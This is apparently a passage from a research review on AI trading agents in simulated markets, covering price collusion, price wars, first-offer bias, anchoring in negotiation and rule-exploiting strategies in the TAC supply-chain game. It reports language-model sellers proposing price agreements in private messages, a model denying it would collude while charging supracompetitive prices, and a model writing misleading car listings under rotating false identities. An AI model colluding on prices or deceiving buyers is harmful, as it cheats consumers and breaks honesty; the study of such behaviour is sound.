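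The raw-history agent did badly against *coin betting*, a learning program that calculates after each round what every possible price would have earned. Coin betting priced one or two steps below the agent's high price and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the agent abandoned its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about $0.19. Another program of this kind, which predicts the rival's price and chooses the best reply, held the agent to 46 percent of the profit in a 100-round run. The language model's success depended heavily on having opponents that learned slowly or followed a fixed rule.

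### Anchor-and-harvest and the old price cycle

When Bichler and colleagues put different kinds of agents in the same market, they found a pattern they call *anchor-and-harvest*. One seller holds a high price, or keeps returning to it, while another undercuts it and takes the customers. The first seller may then briefly cut its price to win some back.

In one run, a raw-history agent faced a summary agent that updated its probabilities every round and could see its rival's prices. After about 45 unstable rounds, both moved to the top of the price range. In the last 100 rounds, the raw-history agent always charged $0.36. The summary agent charged the same price in two thirds of those rounds and one step less in the others, when it took the whole market. It therefore earned 66 percent of the profit. The average price was $0.356, so buyers gained almost nothing from the undercutting.

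The researchers then hid the raw-history agent's prices from the summary agent. The summary agent could no longer price exactly one step below its rival, but it could still tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Prices rose and fell repeatedly. The raw-history agent raised its price, the summary agent followed at a lower price, and the raw-history agent occasionally undercut it before raising its price again. The average price was $0.26, and the summary agent earned 71 percent of the profit.

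A market with three raw-history agents came closest to the IBM cycle. Its lowest price repeatedly fell towards cost and then jumped back, staying between about $0.11 and $0.35 for most of the run. The individual steps of the cycle match less closely.

| | IBM best-responders, five sellers | Language-model sellers in Bichler and colleagues' market |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the price | Whichever seller reprices when the margin has become too thin | Often a raw-history agent, at no fixed point |
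| What it earns right after the jump | A small profit from buyers who check only one seller | Nothing while a rival charges less |
| Where undercutting stops | At about 0.02, a floor set by buyers' habits | One step below the ceiling in one run, near cost in others |
| What sellers know | Rivals' current prices and how buyers search | Their own past results and, in most runs, rivals' past prices |
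| Timing | One seller at a time | All sellers at once |

The profit after a price jump matters most in explaining why the seller made it. An IBM seller went back to 0.5 because this was the most profitable price at that moment, whatever its rivals did next. In the market for identical goods, a seller that charges more than its rival has no customers, so a jump is profitable only if the rival raises its price too. When prices are low, the seller risks little profit by trying. Two sellers sharing the market at $0.113 earn $6.50 each per round, compared with $130 each at the ceiling, so one round of sharing the market at the ceiling makes up for twenty rounds without a sale.

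The raw-history agents' notes fit this account. Bichler and colleagues report that agents in high-price markets often reason that a price cut could lead the rival to charge less later, and sometimes reject a cut that would be profitable now. If the notes reflect what determined the price, these agents resemble IBM's forward-looking Q-learning seller more than its best-responders. The old price pattern has returned in some of these markets, but apparently for a different reason.

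How often it returns is unknown, because each mixed market and each market with three or four agents was run only once, for 300 rounds. Small changes in which agents took part led to very different price paths. In the market with four raw-history agents, all four kept their prices at the ceiling from round 74 onward, while prices in both three-seller markets that combined the two kinds of agent ended near cost.

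Which agent earns more can also depend on the language model. In one pairing, one agent saw the raw history, while the other saw summaries and named a single price. Both could see each other's prices. The agent with summaries earned 86 percent of the profit with Gemini 3 Flash, but the raw-history agent earned 96 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra and a medium amount of reasoning.

### When sellers go bankrupt

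In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) observed a much more destructive price war. Five firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm started with $500, bought stock at $1 per unit and set a price every day. It also paid $2 a day in overhead and a 5 percent tax on its cash. An average of 30 buyers arrived each day, and each bought from the cheapest of the sellers it checked. A firm that ran out of cash left the market for good.

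The researchers ran each version three times, for a total of 15 firms per version. When buyers checked three sellers, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 10 of the 15 run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt after prices fell below the cost of the product. The survivors then raised prices to about three and a half times cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their prices settled at 1.94 times cost. Neither the market nor the model alone can explain the collapse, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided it in the same market and Gemini 3 Flash kept prices high in Bichler and colleagues' experiments.

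Several differences between the two markets could account for the opposite results:

- **Prices below cost.** Bichler and colleagues' market accepts no price below $0.10, so a price war there can wipe out profits but cannot cause losses. Firms in Agent Bazaar can sell each unit for less than they paid for it.
- **The cost of waiting.** A seller with no customers in the first market can keep a high price for as long as it likes. In Agent Bazaar, overhead and tax would use up the initial $500 in about 51 days if a firm sold nothing.
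- **The reward for outlasting rivals.** Bankrupt firms never return, so a price war can end with one seller in control. In the market for identical goods, the rival is always back in the next round.
- **The customers of an expensive seller.** If each buyer checks three different sellers out of five, the cheapest gets 60 percent of buyers, the next gets 30 percent, the third gets 10 percent and the other two get none. The most expensive IBM seller kept 5 percent, which was enough to make a return to the monopoly price worthwhile.

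Neither study varied all these conditions separately, so their relative importance can only be inferred. Memory length is a less likely cause. Agent Bazaar's firms saw only three days of history, but a shorter raw history did not lower prices in Bichler and colleagues' tests.

Karten and colleagues varied how many sellers each buyer compared. They also added stabilizing firms, which were prompted never to sell below cost or follow competitors' price cuts. When buyers compared all five sellers, more than 65 percent of firms failed regardless of the model used, even when all five were stabilizing firms. As in the IBM simulations, competition was harsher when buyers were better informed.

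These failures must have causes other than undercutting below cost. Firms that obey the stabilizing prompt do not sell at a loss, but when every buyer finds the cheapest seller, the others have no income to cover their overhead. When each buyer checked only one seller, a price cut could not take customers from other firms, yet two or three of every 15 firms still went bankrupt with three stabilizing firms in the market. Some of the agents probably bought too much stock or misjudged their prices.

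Training was more successful. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, taught a small version of Qwen 3.5 to hold a price above cost. In the training simulations, the survival rate of the other, more competitive firms rose from zero to 68 percent. These firms could undercut the trained firm's price, much as rivals could undercut the raw-history agent's price in the anchor-and-harvest runs.

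### Meeting the same rival again

The two-seller experiments described so far kept the same sellers together throughout. Arslan and colleagues tested whether this matters. They trained groups of four sellers for 8,000 rounds, either in permanent pairs or in pairs that changed at random intervals. Each seller contained a small language model, but a Q-learning table in effect chose its prices, so the main result applies to Q-learning, the older kind of program.

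Averaged over training, permanent pairs of sellers earned more by 27 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and they earned more in all 20 comparisons. They also earned more when the sellers could not see each other's prices, and that difference lasted until the end of training. A program cannot punish a price cut that it cannot detect, so the threat of retaliation did not cause these higher prices. When the sellers could see each other's prices, the difference had shrunk by the end of training and was no longer statistically clear.

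One possible explanation is that the two programs learn from the same lucky accidents. If both happen to charge a high price in the same round, both earn well, and each raises its estimate of what its price earns. Sellers that keep meeting share many such rounds, so their estimates rise together. Arslan and colleagues predicted several results from this explanation before testing it. Only about half were in the predicted direction, so the explanation remains tentative.

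They also prompted untrained language models to set prices directly. When the prompt left out the rival's price, two sizes of Qwen2.5 earned more in permanent pairs than in pairs that changed every round. The differences were 38 and 55 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. But the smaller model's permanent pairs did only slightly better than random pricing, and most of the difference came from low prices among the sellers that kept changing partners. When the prompt included the rival's price, the effect appeared in one set of runs but not in the next. Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B set high prices in both arrangements. A platform that rotates competitors might therefore lower the prices that some models set without affecting those set by others.

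### Sellers who can talk

All the high prices described so far arose without useful communication. Arslan and colleagues let some sellers exchange short messages, but in a check on one set of runs, the small models wrote the same sentence whatever was happening in the market.

More capable models have used private messages to propose fixed prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. In each of eight rounds, buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between its bid and asking price. The prompt told each agent to maximise its profit and explained how to send private messages, but did not suggest a use for them.

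Sellers running on models from several developers proposed minimum prices, and some offered to take turns making the best sale. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to the other sellers, "We must stay firm and not undercut." Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and rated how illegal each agent's conduct was on a scale of 10. The share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4.

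These percentages do not measure how much the sellers raised prices. The post does not compare prices with and without the message channel, and a human judge might have scored the conversations differently. In some of the cases o3 flagged, a buyer and a seller had agreed on a price, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. The agents' prompt also stated that a separate system handled risk checks, which may have made them less cautious. Still, models proposed price agreements in their messages that nobody had asked for.

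Andon Labs, which tests language models by having them run simulated vending businesses, has reported similar behavior. Fish and colleagues cite its 2026 experiment, in which models used other means of communication to collude. Karten and colleagues mention its Vending-Bench Arena, where competing models in effect formed price cartels. Neither summary includes the prices or the number of runs, so these results do not yet show how much communication adds to what models achieve through prices alone.

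The early pricing programs couldn't propose a high price to their rivals, so they had to reach one by trial and error. A language model can propose one in its first message, but its rivals may still gain by undercutting the agreed price, so the price may not hold.

Testing how a model sets prices is more reliable than asking it whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not, but GPT-4 agents had charged supracompetitive prices without communicating. A competition authority could recognise a written agreement more easily than this kind of pricing. Arslan and colleagues point out that some readings of competition law require an agreement between firms, and that sellers who reach high prices without communicating have not made one.

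## The advantage of acting first

A trader can gain by repricing or answering a customer sooner than its rivals, or by making the opening offer in a bargain. The IBM researchers found in 2000 that faster pricebots had an advantage, and a Microsoft team found in 2025 that faster language-model sellers did too. The fast seller wins the customer in both markets, but for different reasons, and this difference affects what happens to prices. Opening offers have been studied separately, in both theory and experiments.

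### Repricing faster than rivals

In the IBM market, a best-responder that reprices during a price war becomes the cheapest seller until another seller reprices. Kephart and colleagues found through analysis and simulation that if every seller follows the best-response rule, the one that reprices fastest earns the most. They thought this would probably hold for other pricing rules too.

Suppose one of the five sellers reprices four times as often as each of the others. It then makes four of every eight price changes, so while prices are falling it is the cheapest about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time if all five repriced equally often. The cheapest seller attracts 65 percent of buyers and the most expensive 5 percent, so the faster seller gains many more buyers by being the cheapest more often.

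Every seller therefore has a reason to reprice faster than its rivals, and Kephart and colleagues thought an arms race inevitable. Because a best-responder needs its rivals' current prices, faster repricing would also mean more price queries. They imagined Amazon repricing a million titles a day and collecting its competitors' prices through the shopbot DealPilot. At 20 seconds per query, DealPilot would be working on about 230 of Amazon's queries at any moment. If Barnes & Noble then checked a million titles every hour, Borders checked them every ten minutes, and another dozen booksellers followed, the total could exceed a billion queries a day. Shopbots made their money from advertising and sales commissions, so DealPilot would earn nothing from queries by pricebots, which don't read advertisements or buy books.

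One remedy was for shopbots to charge pricebots for each price comparison. Even at a tenth of a cent per comparison, Borders would pay $144,000 a day in this example, so a seller would stop sending queries once another one brought in less than it cost. Kephart and colleagues expected booksellers to start charging shopbots for their prices in turn, perhaps using a second pricebot to set the fee.

Another remedy was to set prices only when buyers ask for them, since a seller gains nothing by changing them more often. Books.com already set its price only when a customer showed interest in a book. But if Borders did the same, each shop would have to look up the other's price before setting its own, and the two programs could query each other forever. Kephart and colleagues proposed a reverse auction for each purchase, in which the booksellers bid against one another and the lowest bidder has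 to sell at that price. A seller that reprices quickly then has much less of an advantage, because the buyer doesn't commit until the bidding ends.

### How Magentic Marketplace works

In October 2025, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft described Magentic Marketplace, a market in which an *assistant agent* shops for a customer and a *service agent* sells for a business. In the restaurant version, each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as a crispy flautas plate from a place with outdoor seating and live music. Several businesses sell those items at different prices, but only some of them have the right amenities. Another version replaces the restaurants with home-repair contractors. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller one has 33 and 99.

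The assistant first searches for businesses and receives their names and descriptions. It then writes to the ones it chooses to ask about prices and amenities. A business can reply in ordinary prose or send an order proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. The assistant can then ask more questions, wait for other proposals or pay for one it has received. Businesses cannot search for customers, so they can make an offer only after an assistant contacts them.

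The researchers measured what each purchase was worth to the customer with the formula

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price paid, *V* is twice the average price of the wanted items, and *F* is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity and 0 otherwise. If the items cost $11 on average, a suitable order at $10 is worth $22 − $10 = $12. The same order from a restaurant without live music is worth −$10, since the customer has paid for something that doesn't meet the request. *Consumer welfare* is the total over all completed purchases.

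The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. It also tested GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b, which anyone can download. It ran each experiment five times. Qwen3-14b did badly throughout, sometimes stopping before paying and sometimes buying without apparent criteria.

In the easiest condition, perfect search, each assistant received the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, but still had to find out the details and choose. GPT-4.1 came very close to the highest possible welfare. The paper reports the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Bansal and colleagues name GPT-5 and both Claude models instead in their blog post. In the more realistic condition, the assistant wrote its own search query and paged through the results ten at a time. Welfare was lower, but the proprietary models still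 did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu and ignoring amenities.

Welfare fell as the limit on the assistants' search results rose from 3 to 100. The drop was 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper describes this as a decline "with scale", but the number of traders stayed at 100 customers and 300 businesses. A shopper that compares options well would lose little from a longer list, since it can ignore the extra entries.

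Contacting more businesses did not solve the problem. Most models contacted only a few, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business and sent over 110 messages per customer when the list was longest, yet its welfare fell by about a fifth. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an assistant which contacts many unsuitable businesses fills its memory with irrelevant text and receives more unsuitable proposals early on. An assistant that tends to accept early proposals will then often accept a bad one.

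### Buyers who take the first offer

To measure that tendency, the researchers recorded how often each assistant accepted the first, second or third proposal to arrive. Their blog post gives these shares.

| Assistant's model | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
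| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 showed the weakest bias. In the contractor market, it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. The paper summarises the overall pattern as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

The exact ratio deserves little weight, because every percentage in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each row covers only about 15 purchases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 14 to 1 would then depend on a single purchase from the third seller. The paper also doesn't state whether the three proposals differed in price or quality. If they were equally good, the customer lost nothing when the assistant accepted the first one, and the test shows only that assistants don't wait, not that they would miss a better offer. The evidence of harm comes from the experiments with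 longer search results, where the businesses did differ, but the bias was only one of several possible causes there.

A separate test used three identical businesses and changed only their order in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4b chose the last business 57.1 percent of the time for restaurants and 66.7 percent for contractors, against 33.3 percent expected by chance. So the stronger models' preference for the first proposal does not extend to the first search result. Search results appear all at once, but proposals can arrive one at a time, so an assistant can pay for the first before seeing the second.

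Speed helps sellers in both markets, but for different reasons. In the IBM market, a fast seller won customers because it had the lowest price when they looked. Buyers who checked all five prices always bought from the cheapest seller, however fast the others were. In Magentic Marketplace, a fast seller wins because the buyer stops looking once it has that seller's offer.

The two causes also push prices in opposite directions. In the IBM market, a seller that reprices faster undercuts its rivals sooner. But a buyer who takes the first offer resembles the quarter of IBM's buyers who checked only one price. If every buyer behaved like that, a lower price would win no extra customers, and each seller would earn the most by charging the monopoly price of 0.5. Sellers would compete on reply speed instead. Bansal and colleagues' experiments could not show prices rising this way, because their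 agents did not learn from one sale to the next.

### Getting an agent to compare

Among the older remedies, the reverse auction suits this problem better than a charge for each quote because it collects every bid before anyone chooses. The charge would discourage sellers from checking one another's prices, but it would also give a buyer that already compares too few offers another reason to stop. A marketplace could approximate the auction by holding all proposals until a deadline and then delivering them together, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

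Indirect support comes from an experiment on reading rather than shopping. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents (2026)* gave ten models search results, with some documents supporting a wrong answer and others the right one. When the models searched for and opened documents themselves, moving the document with the wrong answer to the top made nine of the ten more likely to adopt that answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all five documents in full at the start, the study detected an order effect in only one model.

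The results for Claude Opus 5 suggest why. In trials that listed the wrong document first, the model adopted the wrong answer 43 percent of the time when it had not opened the document with the right answer, and never in the 58 trials when it had. The model chose which documents to open, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways, and the version with all documents supplied was probably easier. Still, both comparisons fit an agent that judges well once it has seen the alternatives but often doesn't look at them. The results also show that order can affect newer models than those in Microsoft's tests.

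*PriceBench (2026)* tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand. A model must first pass a check for order effects, because a choice that depends on which option came first reveals little about the model's preferences.

Collecting more offers has costs of its own. *Parallelism or Concession? (2026)* considers buyer agents that bargain with several sellers at once. If each seller independently accepts a given bid with probability *F*, the chance that at least one of *N* sellers accepts is

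1 − (1 − *F*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

With *F* = 0.3, the chance that at least one seller accepts is 30 percent with one seller and 66 percent with three, so a buyer can contact more sellers instead of raising its bid. But the tenth seller adds only about one percentage point, and every conversation takes time and money. With three sellers, there is also a 22 percent chance that at least two accept, which can leave the buyer committed to two purchases when it wanted one. A purchasing system therefore needs to limit the number of conversations and control which agreement becomes final.

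Instructing models to be less hasty may not be enough to stop them from settling early. In *PrefBench (2026)*, language models acted as sellers who did not know how much each buyer was willing to pay. Although the prompt showed how many turns remained and warned against aiming only for immediate acceptance, the models reached most agreements in the first round. They closed over 99 percent of deals but earned far less than a simple rule that lowered the price gradually. A more detailed prompt made DeepSeek V4 Flash close even more deals at an even lower average profit. These sellers dealt with one buyer at a time and had no rival offers to compare, which suggests that first-proposal bias may partly reflect a wider eagerness to reach an agreement.

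Training looks more promising. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets (2026)* used reinforcement learning to train a seller that could talk to three buyers. The buyers opened with nearly identical bids, from $9.00 to $10.50, whatever their budgets. Before training, the seller pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50 and never tested whether the other two would pay more, though one had a much larger budget. After training, it spent its first three turns quoting each buyer the list price of $34.99. Two barely raised their bids. The third went from $10.45 to $18.00 and eventually paid $32.50. The trained seller captured 84.7 percent of the available surplus in this example, compared with 1.5 percent for the untrained one. The comparison comes from individual transcripts, so it shows how the seller's behavior changed, but not how large the change usually is.

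### Why the first proposer can do better

The trained seller gained partly by naming a high price and holding to it. Economists have a standard explanation for why the side that proposes first can do better even when neither side makes a mistake. In a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two people divide a sum of money by taking turns proposing a split. Whoever rejects a proposal makes the next one, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. With a discount factor of δ, which is less than 1, a dollar received in the next round is worth only δ dollars now.

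Let *x* be the share that the proposer keeps. If the other side rejects the offer, it becomes the proposer and can expect *x* in the next round, which is worth δ*x* today. The first proposer therefore has to offer δ*x* to secure agreement, and it has no reason to offer more. It keeps the rest:

*x* = 1 − δ*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 of the total and the other side gets 0.474. With δ = 0.5, each round of delay halves the value of the total, and the first proposer gets 0.667. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches one half each. Rubinstein proved that if neither side believes threats the other would not carry out, they agree in the first round, and only one division is possible for a given δ.

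The result depends on having no final round. Suppose the second proposal is the last, and rejecting it leaves both sides with nothing. The second proposer could then claim the whole sum, which is worth 0.9 of the total today if δ = 0.9. The first proposer would have to offer that much and would keep only 0.1. An experiment that limits the number of turns can therefore favor the side that speaks last.

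An opening offer can also reveal what a trader knows. In the supply-chain bargaining that *When LLM Agents Negotiate (2026)* studies, the buyer is one of two types, each with a different best order, and the seller doesn't know which. In the theoretical benchmark, a buyer that opens reveals its type through its offer, and the seller accepts in the first round. A seller that opens has to make its offer without knowing the buyer's type. In one case with an impatient buyer, one type accepts the seller's offer, while the other rejects it and makes its own in the second round. Who opens therefore affects how soon the parties agree, as well as how they divide the gains.

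### The opening number as an anchor

Rubinstein's proposer gains only because delay leaves both sides worse off. An excessive demand would not help, since the other side would reject it. People are less consistent than the players in this model. Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler reported in 2001 that the side making the first offer got a better result, whether buyer or seller, and that the first offer strongly predicted the final price. They explained this by *anchoring*, in which people's judgement shifts towards a number they have just heard. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on its own target, the opponent's reservation price or what the opponent would do if the talks failed.

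An experiment can separate anchoring from losses from delay by having the same side open each time and changing only its opening price. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models? (2025)* had a GPT-4o seller open with an unusually high price as an anchor. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. With these targets fixed, raising the seller's opening price from $2,550 to $2,850 raised the agreed price from $2,150 to $2,400. Agreed prices were also higher with the anchor across the simulations as a whole. Yet in 32 of the 50 cases that the researchers examined closely, the buyer expressed more satisfaction with the anchor than without it.

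*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators (2026)* varied both the opening price and which side made the first offer. When the seller of a camera opened, it asked for either $550 or $520, and the higher opening price generally led to a higher final price. The average final price was lower still when the buyer opened. That result fits both Rubinstein's model and anchoring, but the effect of the seller's opening price is harder to explain by the cost of delay. Some of that effect could be reasonable inference, because a buyer that knows little about cameras may treat a high asking price as a sign of high value.

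Anchoring also affects traders who have several possible partners. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs (2026)* placed language models in a double auction, where buyers post bids and sellers post asks. When a seller opened, the rules required the next seller to ask for less but did not constrain buyers' first bids. Those bids still clustered around the opening ask, and sellers' first asks clustered around the opening bid when a buyer opened. The opening offer varied widely from run to run, so the anchor depended a good deal on chance.

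Some models resist better than others. When OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, replaced GPT-4o as the buyer, it agreed on a lower price in 35 of 50 selected negotiations. In the apartment negotiation, it kept pressing for its own target price, one of the tactics that protected people in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments.

Thinking about the opponent also protected people, but it has helped language models less. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over several attributes of a deal at once and told some of them what the other side valued. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better results. They often conceded something the other side wanted without asking for something they valued in return, and the final agreements depended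 more on the opening offers than on what either side cared about most. Requiring agents to name the concession they wanted in return before each offer made individual turns look more strategic, but it didn't make the agreements more efficient.

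## Exploiting the rules of the market

In 2003, the Trading Agent Competition's new supply-chain game gave agents another reason to act first, because suppliers charged half price on the opening day. Most teams programmed their agents to exploit the discount, and when demand turned out to be low, everyone lost money. One team's attempt to block its rivals ended up raising average profits. Markets of language-model agents also have gaps in their rules, but there is much less evidence that the models find them on their own.

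### A discount on the first day

Six agents each run a company that assembles personal computers for 220 simulated days of 15 seconds each. Every computer needs a processor, a motherboard, memory and a hard disk, which the agents buy from eight suppliers that follow fixed rules. Simulated customers request particular models and buy from the agent with the lowest price, if it is within their limit. The most profitable agent wins, and stock left over at the end is worth nothing.

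To buy parts, an agent sends a supplier up to ten requests a day, each with a quantity and a delivery date. The supplier replies the next day with a price that depends on how much capacity it has free. Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues, in *Value-Driven Procurement in the TAC Supply Chain Game*, give the formula, which can be written as

price = *b* × (1 − 0.5 × *κ* / (500 × *i*)),

where *b* is the part's base price, *i* is the number of days until delivery, *κ* is the number of units the supplier can still promise in that time, and 500 is its normal daily output. For delivery in 30 days, a supplier can normally make 15,000 units. If it has already promised 6,000 of them, *κ* is 9,000 and the price is 70 percent of *b*. Before anyone has ordered, *κ* is 15,000 and the price is half of *b*, the lowest it will ever be. The formula depends only on earlier commitments, so even a huge order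 doesn't raise its own price.

Parts looked like a safe investment on the first day, when agents could buy them at half the base price. *Analysis and Design of Supply-Driven Strategies in TAC SCM* (Ketter, Kryzhnyaya and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a computer whose four parts have base prices totalling $1,850, which an agent could buy for $925. The most customers would pay for the computer ranged from 75 to 125 percent of the base price, or about $1,390 to $2,310.

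### Why everyone ordered and everyone could lose

An agent that ordered months' worth of parts on the first day got them cheaply and left less supplier capacity for its rivals, who faced higher prices. Each supplier picked an agent at random, answered its top-priority request, and then picked again. Agents therefore had a reason to ask for as much as possible while the supplier still had capacity.

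Agents had to commit to buying parts before they knew how many computers they could sell. The average number of customer requests started anywhere between 80 and 320 a day and then drifted. When demand was low, agents that had already committed to parts kept cutting their prices to sell the finished computers. Ketter and colleagues compare two games. In one, with about 300 requests a day, all six agents made between $7.9 million and $31.2 million each. In the other, with about 99 requests a day, all six lost between $10.4 million and $39.8 million each.

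In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues describe how the practice spread. They were members of the University of Michigan team that built the agent Deep Maize. In its first qualifying game, the University of Texas agent TacTex requested 8,000 of each component from each supplier. More teams adopted the strategy over the following weeks, although nobody discussed it on the tournament's message boards. By the second seeding round in July, every agent ranked above Deep Maize ordered heavily on the first day.

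### Deep Maize blocks its rivals

Deep Maize's designers had also noticed the discount, but they had built their agent to forecast demand and buy parts as it needed them, which was of little use if everyone bought on the first day. At first they had Deep Maize treat the first day like any other, to avoid encouraging the practice. In the first semifinal it ordered fairly heavily and finished fourth in its group. For the next day's games, the team switched on a strategy to block the other agents' orders.

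Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 units of every component it made, to arrive by day 30. This was 170 days' worth of output, too much to deliver on time. The rules required the supplier to offer a choice between as many units as it could deliver by day 30, at most 14,000, and the full order by about day 172. The supplier also reserved capacity for the full order until Deep Maize replied, so agents whose requests it processed later that day could get parts only after day 172. Deep Maize then accepted the smaller delivery, which released the rest of the capacity.

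The organisers had foreseen this kind of blocking, so declining a supplier's offer lowered an agent's priority for later requests. This was a weak deterrent because most agents cared mainly about the first day. During the second semifinal, someone asked in the tournament chatroom why they couldn't get hard disks.

On the first day, agents in Deep Maize's group together ordered an average of 27,377 units of each component from each supplier, about a quarter of normal output for the whole game. Agents in the other group ordered an average of 70,744, or nearly two thirds. The average agent earned $7.02 million in Deep Maize's group and lost $17.51 million in the other.

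Different agents played in each group, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, Deep Maize's presence alone doesn't explain the gap, because in the first semifinal, before Deep Maize started blocking, the group without it was more profitable. Across all the semifinals and the final, agents averaged a profit of $3.97 million in games with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million in games without it, though the difference was only marginally significant. Blocking helped when demand was low, because agents had committed to fewer parts, but it reduced profits in the games with the highest demand.

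Deep Maize came second in the final. The winner, McGill University's RedAgent, bought about 40 percent of its parts after the first three days and could adapt to the blocking. Cornell's WhiteBear bought parts only on the first day and finished last of the six.

### What the game theory adds

Estelle and colleagues then ran simulations in which every agent was a version of Deep Maize, so the agents differed only in whether they ordered heavily or normally on the first day. The researchers ran at least 30 games for each combination. Without blocking, each additional heavy buyer reduced the six agents' combined profit by $20.9 million.

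The incentives differed slightly from the Prisoner's Dilemma that the IBM researchers found among pricing programs. If each agent sticks to one strategy, the only equilibrium has four agents ordering heavily and two ordering normally, so a fifth agent would not gain by ordering heavily too. The table instead describes equilibria in which all the agents choose at random with the same probabilities.

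| | Without a blocking agent | With a blocking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ordering heavily | 0.82 | 0.03 or 0.99 |
| Expected profit per agent | −$9.59 million | $5.92 million or $7.01 million |
| Most an agent could gain by changing its first-day strategy, whatever mix the others use | $10.6 million | $0.97 million |

There are two equilibria when a blocking agent is present, and agents make money in both. Even when nearly all agents try to order heavily, the blocked requests do little damage.

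Deep Maize's move served its own interests and also helped others. When the researchers let every agent choose between ordering heavily, ordering normally and blocking, the equilibrium probability of blocking was 0.58. With six agents, the chance that at least one blocks is 1 − 0.42⁶, or more than 99 percent. These numbers apply to agents that otherwise behave like Deep Maize, so a more varied group of agents could have a different equilibrium.

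### Changing the rules took two attempts

For 2004, the organisers revised the suppliers' prices, divided customers into market segments and charged agents for storing parts. First-day orders were still very high in the qualifying round, so the organisers raised storage costs fivefold. Even then, first-day orders in games without blocking were 14 percent higher than in 2003, as Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*.

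They spent six months running 2,670 simulated games to find out why. Higher storage costs reduced first-day orders, but not by enough. In the most stable outcomes at the tournament's average charge of 100 percent a year, agents ordered between a third and a half of the suppliers' capacity for the entire game on the first day. At 320 percent a year, the share was still roughly 30 to 37 percent, and the agents almost always lost money. If any storage charge could have ended the rush, it would have made the game unprofitable.

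The revised prices stopped Deep Maize's form of blocking by making the partial deliveries it relied on expensive. But an entrant called FreeAgent found another form. It blocked first-day orders for every part except processors, which account for about half the cost of a computer's parts, and bought its own processors cheaply that day. FreeAgent won the final with an average profit of $10.28 million. Deep Maize, now a victim of blocking, lost $5.12 million on average and ended its games with thousands of unsold parts.

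This time blocking seems to have hurt the market as a whole. Jordan, Kiekintveld and colleagues, in *Market Efficiency, Sales Competition, and the Bullwhip Effect*, compared each tournament with what a central planner who knew all supply and demand in advance could have achieved. Efficiency by this measure fell from 73.1 percent in the 2004 semifinals to 54.3 percent in the final, a drop they attribute to FreeAgent. One likely reason is that FreeAgent blocked only some of the parts. Its rivals could still buy processors on the first day, but some never obtained enough of the other parts to use the processors.

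In 2005, the organisers penalised blocking directly by making suppliers charge more to agents that requested far more parts than they bought. They also raised suppliers' normal output from 500 to 550 units a day. Efficiency in the final reached 87.7 percent, and the share of customer requests that received no bid fell from about 40 percent to 19 percent. Jordan and colleagues warn that the rule changes make different years hard to compare and that starting production early still had some benefit, but the distortion was clearly smaller.

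### One seller with many names

A market of language-model agents could repeat this episode if its rules contain a gap, the agents notice it, and enough of them use it to change the market. The gap is the easiest of these for an experimenter to supply. Karten and colleagues built one into Agent Bazaar, the project that also produced the price collapse described earlier. In its used-car market, a dishonest seller can replace a bad reputation with a new account. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a *Sybil attack*.

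Twelve seller accounts offered cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest seller controlled 3, 6 or 9 of the accounts, and all its cars were in poor condition. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, described them as better than they were, using five writing styles so that the listings didn't look alike. A car in poor condition was worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer who paid $42,500 for one advertised as in mint condition lost $37,500.

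Buyers, also language models, saw up to five listings at a time with prices, descriptions and seller reputations. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a false account's reputation fell below 0.3, the dishonest seller closed the account and opened another, which started at 0.8.

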